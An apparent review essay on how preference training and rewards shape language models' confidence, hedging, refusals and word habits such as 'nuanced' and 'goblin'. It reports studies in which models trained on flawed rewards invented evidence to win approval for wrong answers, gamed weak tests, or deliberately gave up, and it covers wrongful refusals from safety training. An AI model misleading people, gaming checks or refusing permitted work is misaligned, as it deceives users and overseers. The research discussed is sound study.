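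Labellers also overlook more mistakes in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

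| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the uncertain ones, yet crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many. The researchers' error rates are rough, since they checked only about 60 answers per instruction and knew what they were testing. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, but length can't explain why crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers when the researchers found more.

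This suggests how a reward for confident wording could arise without anyone intending it. If labellers miss errors in assertive answers, those answers win comparisons they should lose, and the reward model can learn to favour assertiveness. In the same study, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores.

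### A number at the end of the answer

Stated confidence is easier to test, because a researcher can change it without changing the answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the better and worse answers to questions from RewardBench. They compared each answer with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to the same answer with a random low one (0 to 3). A sensible reward model would favour the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one. In a harder test, they gave the worse answer the high score and the better answer the low one.

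| Reward model | Prefers high score on the better answer | Prefers high score on the worse answer | Picks the worse answer, no scores | Picks the worse answer when it has the high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 after DPO (implicit reward) | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, corrected | 64% | 38% | 18% | 31% |

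ArmoRM and the uncorrected Llama reward model nearly always scored a response higher when it stated a higher confidence score, even if the answer was bad. This effect was large enough to reverse ArmoRM's ranking in most pairs. Labellers probably didn't teach this preference directly, since preference data rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models may have generalised from penalising doubtful wording, or they may simply score a response lower when it ends with a self-rating of 1 out of 10.

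The corrected reward model in the last row had extra training on pairs of identical answers with different confidence scores. The training favoured the version with the high score if labellers had preferred the answer, and the version with the low score if they had rejected it. This doesn't require knowing which answers are factually right, but it teaches the reward model to match confidence to labellers' preferences rather than to the truth.

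Leng and colleagues compared two open RLHF models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, to their SFT versions on commonsense questions. The RLHF models mostly gave high confidence scores, while the SFT models gave a wider range. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with several versions of PPO to test whether the reward caused this.

The results were scored by expected calibration error. This method groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right, the error is 20 points. The table averages accuracy and calibration error over six sets of questions, each asked with and without step-by-step reasoning.

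| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: calibration error | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.9% | 38.7 | 58.5% | 36.9 |
| PPO, prompts never ask for confidence | 59.2% | 35.5 | 59.5% | 36.9 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 58.8% | 40.3 | 59.6% | 37.3 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 60.2% | 31.5 | 59.6% | 29.9 |
| Same prompts, adjusted reward | 59.7% | 27.1 | 59.7% | 32.4 |

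Ordinary PPO probably made Llama and Mistral state higher confidence in Leng and colleagues' experiments, though both models were already far too confident after SFT. Leng and colleagues also say that PPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT, but their results don't support this, since calibration error rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons. However, accuracy also improved, which can hide a rise in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, with Llama going from 93.6% to 94.7% and Mistral from 95.4% to 96.4%.

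Ordinary PPO may have had little effect because its prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had almost no scores to affect. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, Llama's estimated confidence rose to 99%, close to answering 10 every time, while Mistral's barely changed.

The corrected reward model provides the best evidence about cause, because the starting model, prompts and algorithm stayed the same. Calibration error was lower than with the original reward model in all 24 comparisons, and Llama's estimated confidence fell from 99% to about 92%. The original reward model's bias therefore inflated the confidence scores the models gave. Most of the overconfidence remained after the correction, which is consistent with it coming mainly from earlier training.

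The last row of the table uses another fix, which leaves the reward model alone. The reward model scores the answer without its confidence line, giving r, and the reward becomes

r + 2 × (r − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above the running average and subtracts 0.8 points from one that scores a point below it.

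Lowering a model's confidence scores does not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was about 56% both after SFT and with the corrected reward model. Guessing would give 50%. The models had mostly learned to state lower confidence rather than to recognise their mistakes. Further training a DPO version of Mistral on the confidence pairs, however, raised this probability from 56% to 63%.

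### Why probabilities sharpen

Training against a reward can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers even if the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and the first earns an extra point of reward for its friendly tone. At a pressure of 2, its probability rises to 92%, although the model has learned nothing about whether it is true. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing in a model trained against ArmoRM, whose probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated during training. The same process may contribute to the firmness that Yao and colleagues measured in released models.

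In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of base and released models on this measure. They gave five pairs of models 22,267 trivia questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average per-token probability of at least 95%. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and the released models each made 560 to 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many.

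Those ratios somewhat overstate the problem, because the released models also gave more correct answers with high probability. The base models were wrong on 3–4% of the answers to which they assigned more than 95% probability, about the error rate those probabilities imply. The released models were wrong on 11–26% of such answers, well above the implied rate.

Averaging over tokens can also overstate a model's confidence in its answer. If a model gives a wrong name a probability of 60% and the nine words around it are certain, the average is just over 95%. Chat models are more likely to answer in full sentences, so the format alone could add confident errors. Huang and colleagues checked this by giving three of the released models the same plain prompts as their base models. The errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They conclude that changes to the model's weights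 account for most of the increase, but their counts suggest otherwise for Qwen3 and Llama. Dropping the chat format removed 66% of the increase in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama, compared with 49% in Mistral.

Part of the effect is nevertheless in the weights, and studies disagree about which training stage puts it there. In a Llama 3.1 lineage with public checkpoints, Huang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the range of likely answers and preference optimisation then widened the top answer's lead. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training one Qwen3 model with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. SFT gave well-calibrated probabilities, while GRPO and DPO sharpened them. Calibration error also fell under GRPO and DPO, but only because the models became more accurate.

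In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), by contrast, SFT alone raised the probabilities of most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. The study tracked training over ten passes through the data, and repeating the same examples that often may raise a model's confidence in their style more than in their content.

For models that reason before answering, the results also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning. After it finished, its confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust than that of models trained in other ways. Post-training does sharpen a model's probabilities, but this is poor evidence that people rewarded confidence, because almost any reward would produce some sharpening.

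### Wrong answers that convince people

The most worrying possibility is that training makes a model better at persuading people that it is right without making it right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which became a common citation for the danger.

In one task, a model built on Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available. These tests stood in for human judges, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

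People then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after PPO |
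|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They spent about as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

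Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the judges' comments suggest that its made-up quotations and statistics were more believable after PPO. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. After PPO, the programs were harder to read but better at passing the tests that judges wrote. One program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

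As a control, the researchers trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or fully working programs. Accuracy went up, and judges' approval of wrong answers rose far less than with the flawed reward. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the flawed reward taught the models to mislead. On the question-answering task, though, the perfect reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not encourage the model to write more coherently. The control therefore can't show whether the flawed reward taught the model to mislead or to write a better argument for whichever option it had picked.

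In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a more basic problem with the study. While trying to build on it, they noticed that their PPO models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They saw in the code that neither reward model received the passage during PPO. Each had only the question, two options and an argument, so it could reward only how plausible the argument sounded.

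The policy was not much better informed, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, the policy could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose along with the reward during PPO, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had slipped from about 52% to 50%.

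Because they changed several things at once, they also ran the new set-up with the passages missing or shortened again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, which is stricter than the original claim. A model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance could still be learning to persuade, and they ran no human study to test this.

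The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time cannot check a long article either, and because shortened inputs are common in practice. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that the line is debatable. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text doesn't mention the omission. The comparison with hurried readers is also strained, since the readers in their study had the passage in front of them, while the reward model that was supposed to imitate them did not.

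The human results are still valid for the models tested, which did win approval for more wrong answers after PPO. This can happen when whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer, which becomes more likely as models take on harder work. But the results don't show that RLHF has this effect when the reward model and the policy can both see the evidence. The repaired experiment suggests that being right may be the easier way to earn reward in that case.

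The programming result is more reliable, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. Its reward came from two simple tests, not human preferences, so the result is evidence about weak checks in general more than about a human taste for confident answers.

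## Hedging and caveats: a trait that different rewards push in opposite directions

Users often complain that chat models add needless caveats. It would be puzzling if preference training caused this, because reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and training on such a reward should make a model hedge less.

Part of the puzzle is that people use "hedging" for several different things.

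| What the model does | Example | Would a list of hedge words find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts a fact | "I think the treaty was signed in 1848, but I'm not certain." | Yes |
| Adds a protective disclaimer | "Please see a doctor before changing your dose." | No |
| Declines to take a side | "There are good arguments for both policies." | No |
| Stays vague | "Many things can affect how well you sleep." | Only if the list includes "can" |

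A reward can discourage one kind of hedge or caveat without discouraging the others. Giving "I'm not certain" a lower score does not train a model to drop its advice to see a doctor. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose vague answers more often than specific ones.

A single "hedging rate" hides the difference between expressing doubt and giving a disclaimer. Suppose that before training, 15 of a model's 100 answers express doubt about a fact and 5 others contain a disclaimer. After training, 5 express doubt and 15 others contain a disclaimer. The rate is 20% both times, although the model now sounds surer of its facts and warns people three times as often. Word lists also count sentences that aren't hedges, such as "You may park here after six," where "may" gives permission.

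### More hedges after instruction tuning

Training does not seem only to discourage doubt, because chat models appear to hedge more than the base models they are built from. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) examines phrases such as "I am not sure" or "fairly certain" that show how sure a speaker is. On two sets of general-knowledge and commonsense questions, base models produced far fewer of these markers than instruction-tuned models did.

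This comparison is weak evidence about the caveats that annoy users, because every model was prompted to include exactly one marker in its answer. A base model that ignores the instruction will produce few markers, so the comparison partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Liu and colleagues also describe the difference as one of "linguistic diversity", so a low count may mean a model kept using the same few phrases.

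The result is also compatible with a reward that penalises doubt. Epistemic markers include expressions of certainty, so a model can use more of them without sounding less sure. The comparison also omits the stages between the base model and the finished one. Suppose a base model hedges in 2% of its answers, SFT raises this to 30%, and preference optimisation cuts it to 15%. The finished model would hedge more than seven times as often as the base model, even though preference optimisation halved the rate. The GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues compared fit this pattern loosely, since only the RLHF version favoured expressions of certainty.

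A hedge is useful only if it indicates how reliable the answer is. Liu and colleagues measured how often seven instruction-tuned models were right when they used each confidence phrase, then used those figures to predict the models' accuracy on new questions. The average error was about 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset and about 18 when they came from a different one. A phrase like "fairly certain" can therefore correspond to a different level of accuracy in answers about law than in answers about maths.

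Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the phrases with the models' consistency instead. They had 13 models answer each question several times and counted how many of the extra answers contradicted the original. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one task to the next, but much of this agreement came from treating the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. Their prompt also asked for markers when the model was uncertain, so neither study shows how models hedge without being asked.

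### Changing what a model earns for doubt

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest experiment on how rewards affect the doubt a model expresses, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Their models answered a question and then stated a confidence from 0 to 100, which the formulas below treat as a number c between 0 and 1. They trained the same starting model with different rewards, some of which depended on c while others ignored it.

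The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another, which they call Brier-1, subtracts a penalty based on a formula that Glenn Brier proposed for judging weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

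p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

The expected reward is highest when c equals p, so a model maximises it by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the expected reward for an answer that is 60% likely to be right when the model states a confidence of 30%, 60% or 90%.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | States 30% | States 60% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
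| Overconfidence-1000 | [1001 ln(1 + 1000c) − 1000c] / D | [ln(1 + 1000c) − 1000c] / D | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

D is a constant, about 5,916, that keeps the largest possible reward at 1. Correctness-only gives the model no reason to state one number rather than another. The other rewards all favour the honest 60%, but they penalise misstated confidence differently. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalises any misstatement, and it penalises understating confidence about twice as much as overstating it. The Brier-log hybrid penalises overstatement much more.

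The researchers tested three small models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The next table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 on BigMath, a collection of maths problems. The last column gives the probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
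| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Correctness-only | 67.4% | 99.1% | 53% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0% | 85.3% | 67% |
| Brier-1 | 66.8% | 69.2% | 82% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8% | 67.4% | 85% |

The starting model, questions, prompt and algorithm were the same in every run, so the reward must have caused the differences. With the correctness-only reward, the model became far more accurate, but its confidence stayed close to 100%. With the Brier-1 reward, it was about as accurate, and its confidence was within three points of its accuracy. Its confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, an improvement that the corrected reward model in Leng and colleagues' PPO experiment did not produce.

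Stated confidence matched accuracy less well on particular kinds of question. On the hardest third of the problems, the model trained with Brier-1 was right 31% of the time but stated an average confidence of 50%. On the easiest third, it was right 95% of the time but stated 86%. On HotpotQA, a set of reading questions, it was still overconfident by 12 points, compared with 33 points under correctness-only training. The other models and datasets mostly showed the same trend, except for Qwen 3 on a harder set of maths problems, where many answers were badly formatted.

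Rewarding honest doubt too strongly can teach a model to stop trying. Under Brier-2, an honest answer that is 40% likely to be right earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below one half. In a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, Brier-2 cut Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 42% to 29%, and the relative loss was largest on the hardest questions. On the harder maths problems, the model got almost nothing right. By the end of training with rewards of this kind, it sometimes wrote only "Unknown" and stated a confidence of zero. Brier-1 avoids this because an honest answer earns, on average, the square of its chance of being right, which is never negative.

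The prompt also asked for a written analysis of uncertainty, but the researchers measured only the number the model stated, not the caveats in its prose. The two may not match, since a model could state 60% after an assertive paragraph, or 99% while still telling the user to see a doctor.

### Rewards that favour caution

Early training for harmlessness is a more likely source of disclaimers. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of preference pairs. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of the two, which the researchers used as the rejected answer. A model trained on such pairs learns what to avoid, and it can avoid nearly all of it by refusing or suggesting professional help. Bai and colleagues reported that many of their early models recommended therapy or professional help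 whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, shows how a single training run can both discourage doubt and encourage caution. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It rewarded an answer using the safety score if the prompt was designed to provoke unsafe answers or if that score was very low, and using the helpfulness score otherwise. A model trained this way can learn to answer questions about history directly while being guarded about medicine. Meta acknowledged that Llama 2 could be overly cautious and give "too many safety details".

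Meta also tuned versions of Llama 2 on the same helpfulness data and increasing amounts of safety data. On harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27%. This is good evidence that safety data causes refusals, but refusals are different from caveats, and the experiment changed the training examples, not only the reward.

Preference data can also favour hedges when it isn't labelled for safety. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied what happens when reward models learn to prefer harmful advice. As a control, they made 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the politer one in each pair as preferred. The preferred answers averaged 6.05 hedge words, 37% more than the 4.43 in the rejected ones, but they were also 29% longer, so they had only about 6% more hedges per token. In one published pair, the rejected answer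 hedges more. It says that headaches "can, in many cases, be related to" caffeine withdrawal or eye strain, while the preferred answer sympathises with the person who has them.

After training on these pairs, the reward model responded more to hedging. On a separate set of answers, the correlation between the gap in reward and the gap in hedge words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The retrained model also preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, which the original never did. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may be partly responsible, since the harmful answers in the test contained more of it. They also raise the possibility that the politer answers were less specific and more reassuring, as the harmful ones were. They did not train a policy with this reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's hedging is unknown.

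Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, traced hedges into a trained model. They edited 96 answers to questions about images from LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers higher, by an average of 0.17 to 0.20 points, from starting scores of 2.1 to 2.4.

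Liang and colleagues treat this as a bias towards style, since the edits left the underlying claims in place. But the judges had flagged more than half of the original answers as describing things that weren't in the image. Saying a nonexistent dog "appears to be" there is less wrong than saying it is there, so the hedged answers may have deserved some of the higher score. The added openings may also have raised the score on their own.

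The researchers then found that, in preference pairs labelled by language-model judges, the preferred answers contained about 1.5 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on those pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges per answer as before, and "seems to be" appeared 4.1 times as often. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a reward can increase hedging in prose, and the change was in the expected direction. However, DPO often makes answers longer, which would raise the number of hedges per answer even if the model hedged no more per sentence.

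A fairer comparison would be to train the same model on the same answers with different labels. Liang and colleagues did this to reduce false descriptions, preferring whichever answer had more of its content supported by the image. Comparing how often the two trained models hedge would show how much of the increase came from the judges' labels and how much from DPO itself.

These judges' results seem to conflict with the lower scores that reward models gave to doubt, but the wording was very different. Fein and colleagues tested answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", whereas "appears to be" sounds like careful observation. A model could learn to avoid the admission and use the impersonal phrase, so its users would see more caveats but fewer admissions of ignorance.

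### Instructions to be careful

Models may also hedge or add caveats because their developers ask them to. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public set of rules for its models first published in May 2024, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Brier-1 gives the same order if not answering earns zero. In the original version of the Model Spec, OpenAI also asked for short disclaimers on subjects such as medicine and law, and for an objective point of view by default.

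Published rules can also shape the reward, however. OpenAI said it intended to give the Model Spec to the people who create its RLHF data. If labellers prefer answers that follow the rules, the reward model can learn to favour caveats, and the trained model may add them even when nothing in the conversation tells it to.

The effects of system prompts are easier to separate from those of training. Llama 2 originally came with a default prompt that told it at length to be safe. In August 2023, after complaints about wrongful refusals, Meta published a notice recommending that the prompt be left out. Meta explained that overly broad instructions to be cautious could cause such refusals. This supports Lambert's view that system prompts partly caused the refusals that users mocked that year. In the notice, Meta did not report how the change affected disclaimers or expressions of doubt.

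No published experiment seems to have varied only the system prompt or only the reward and then counted each kind of caveat separately in ordinary answers. There is less evidence about declining to take a side than about any other kind of caveat.

Instructions don't always make a model express doubt either. In the BigMath experiment, Tan and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 in every run that high confidence would raise its score for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. When the reward depended only on correctness, this was untrue, and the model stated an average confidence of 99% while getting a third of the problems wrong.

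## Overused words: "nuanced" in Llama and goblins in ChatGPT

Single words are easier to trace than caveats because a program can count "nuanced" or "goblin" without judging what the writer meant. Few questions call for either word, so a sudden rise in its use is unlikely to come from better answers. Two researchers at Florida State University looked for the source of "nuanced" in Llama, an open model, and OpenAI looked for the source of "goblin" in ChatGPT.

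### A word that became 85 times as common

By early 2024, readers had noticed words like "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" appearing more often in scientific abstracts, and many blamed ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by comparing the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They took 9,853 abstracts from the medical database PubMed, all published in 2020, before chat models were widely used. Each model continued the first half of every abstract, which produced more than two million words per model.

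| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruct model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base model's rate of 0.6 per million comes from only one or two uses of "nuanced", so the exact size of the increase is unreliable. But the instruct model used the word about a hundred times, far too often to be chance.

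"Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and the instruct model stayed on topic while the base model drifted to other subjects. Some of the other increases may also reflect the instruct model's subject matter or the way it organised its points, more than a preference for particular words. For example, "firstly" and "secondly" both rose steeply, as they would if the model had started numbering its arguments.

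The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the scientists who wrote the real second halves.

Pretraining text is therefore an unlikely source for most of the excess. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had already looked for 21 such words in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, and found them far less often there than in abstracts written by ChatGPT. They also tested a popular theory that ChatGPT picked up "delve" from labellers in countries such as Nigeria. They found no variety of English that used the words especially often, although their samples were small.

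The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training and SFT, because Llama's instruct version had been through both. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most plausible cause, because SFT is not known to cause overuse of words. *The One-Word Census* has since provided a counterexample. It asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints, the base model never gave that answer in 199 valid attempts. The model chose it 14% of the time after SFT, 7% after DPO, and 2% after reinforcement learning. *The One-Word Census* also reports that the word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples, so SFT doesn't need to repeat a word often to make a model favour it.

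SFT can evidently introduce a favourite word that preference training then makes rarer, although picking one word on request differs from writing an abstract, and two smaller models never chose "serendipity" at any stage. So without an SFT checkpoint for Llama 3.2, the word counts can't show which stage introduced "nuanced".

### Would labellers choose these words?

If preference training causes the overuse, people should tend to choose texts that contain the overused words. Juzek and Ward tested this by imitating labellers' work.

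The researchers had Llama's instruct version write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known "AI words", such as "delve", because participants might recognise them. They scored each remaining version by how much more often the instruct model used each of its words than the base model did. A word whose use had risen by 1,000% added one point, so "of", which rose by 2%, added almost nothing. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score and nearly equal lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

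This improved on their 2024 experiment, in which they told ChatGPT to include particular words in an abstract. An abstract that has to include "surpasses" will read badly if the word doesn't fit the study's findings. In the 2025 experiment, the model chose all the words itself.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, in Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere, because AI companies often hire labellers in these places. Each person saw 20 of the pairs. After excluding unreliable participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the suspect words.

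By the main statistical test, a result as far from 50% as the 52.4% observed would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That test treats the ratings as independent, but they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but their significance test compares it with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The model's output implies a margin of error of about three points, or a range of roughly 49% to 55%, so the experiment can't rule out that people had no preference.

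Contrary to the hypothesis, people chose the high-scoring version less often when it contained "nuanced" (46.6% of the time) than when it didn't (54.5%). Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had begun to stand out as a sign of AI writing. Something similar may have happened in their 2024 study, where 201 participants in India showed no significant preference overall but disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. People who labelled data before these words became notorious might have reacted differently. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference for "nuanced" only after collecting the ratings, and they say it needs more data.

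The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. This rate is normal for online studies, but it matters here because Juzek and Ward suspect that labellers in a hurry treat impressive words as a sign of quality. If so, the excluded participants may have resembled real labellers more closely than the careful participants who remained did.

Even a real preference of 52.4% would be too weak to explain the rise in "nuanced" on its own. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1 points. At a pressure of 4, that would raise the odds of a text containing the favoured words by about half. An 85-fold increase would require a pressure of about 46. The reward could still be responsible if it greatly exaggerated labellers' preferences, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models did with length. Nobody has tested this for "nuanced",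 since Juzek and Ward had no access to the preference data or any reward model behind Llama.

### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI did have access to the rewards used to train its models when they developed a habit of comparing things to goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company did not find this alarming at the time, but it looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 produced an even larger increase.

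The first useful clue came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

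That clue linked the goblins to the personality but did not show that a reward had caused them. A prompt that asks for playful language could produce mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may be more likely to ask about fantasy games.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

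Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. But a reward for playfulness could also explain the habit. By Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, such a reward would make goblins more common if the model's most playful answers often contained them.

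OpenAI does not report how many datasets it checked or how large the difference in score was, so the 76.2% is weak evidence of how strongly the reward favoured goblins. The company also searched through several rewards, and one of several will always look worst, even if only by chance. But the reward that stood out belonged to the personality that had already stood out in the usage figures, so a coincidence is unlikely.

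### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

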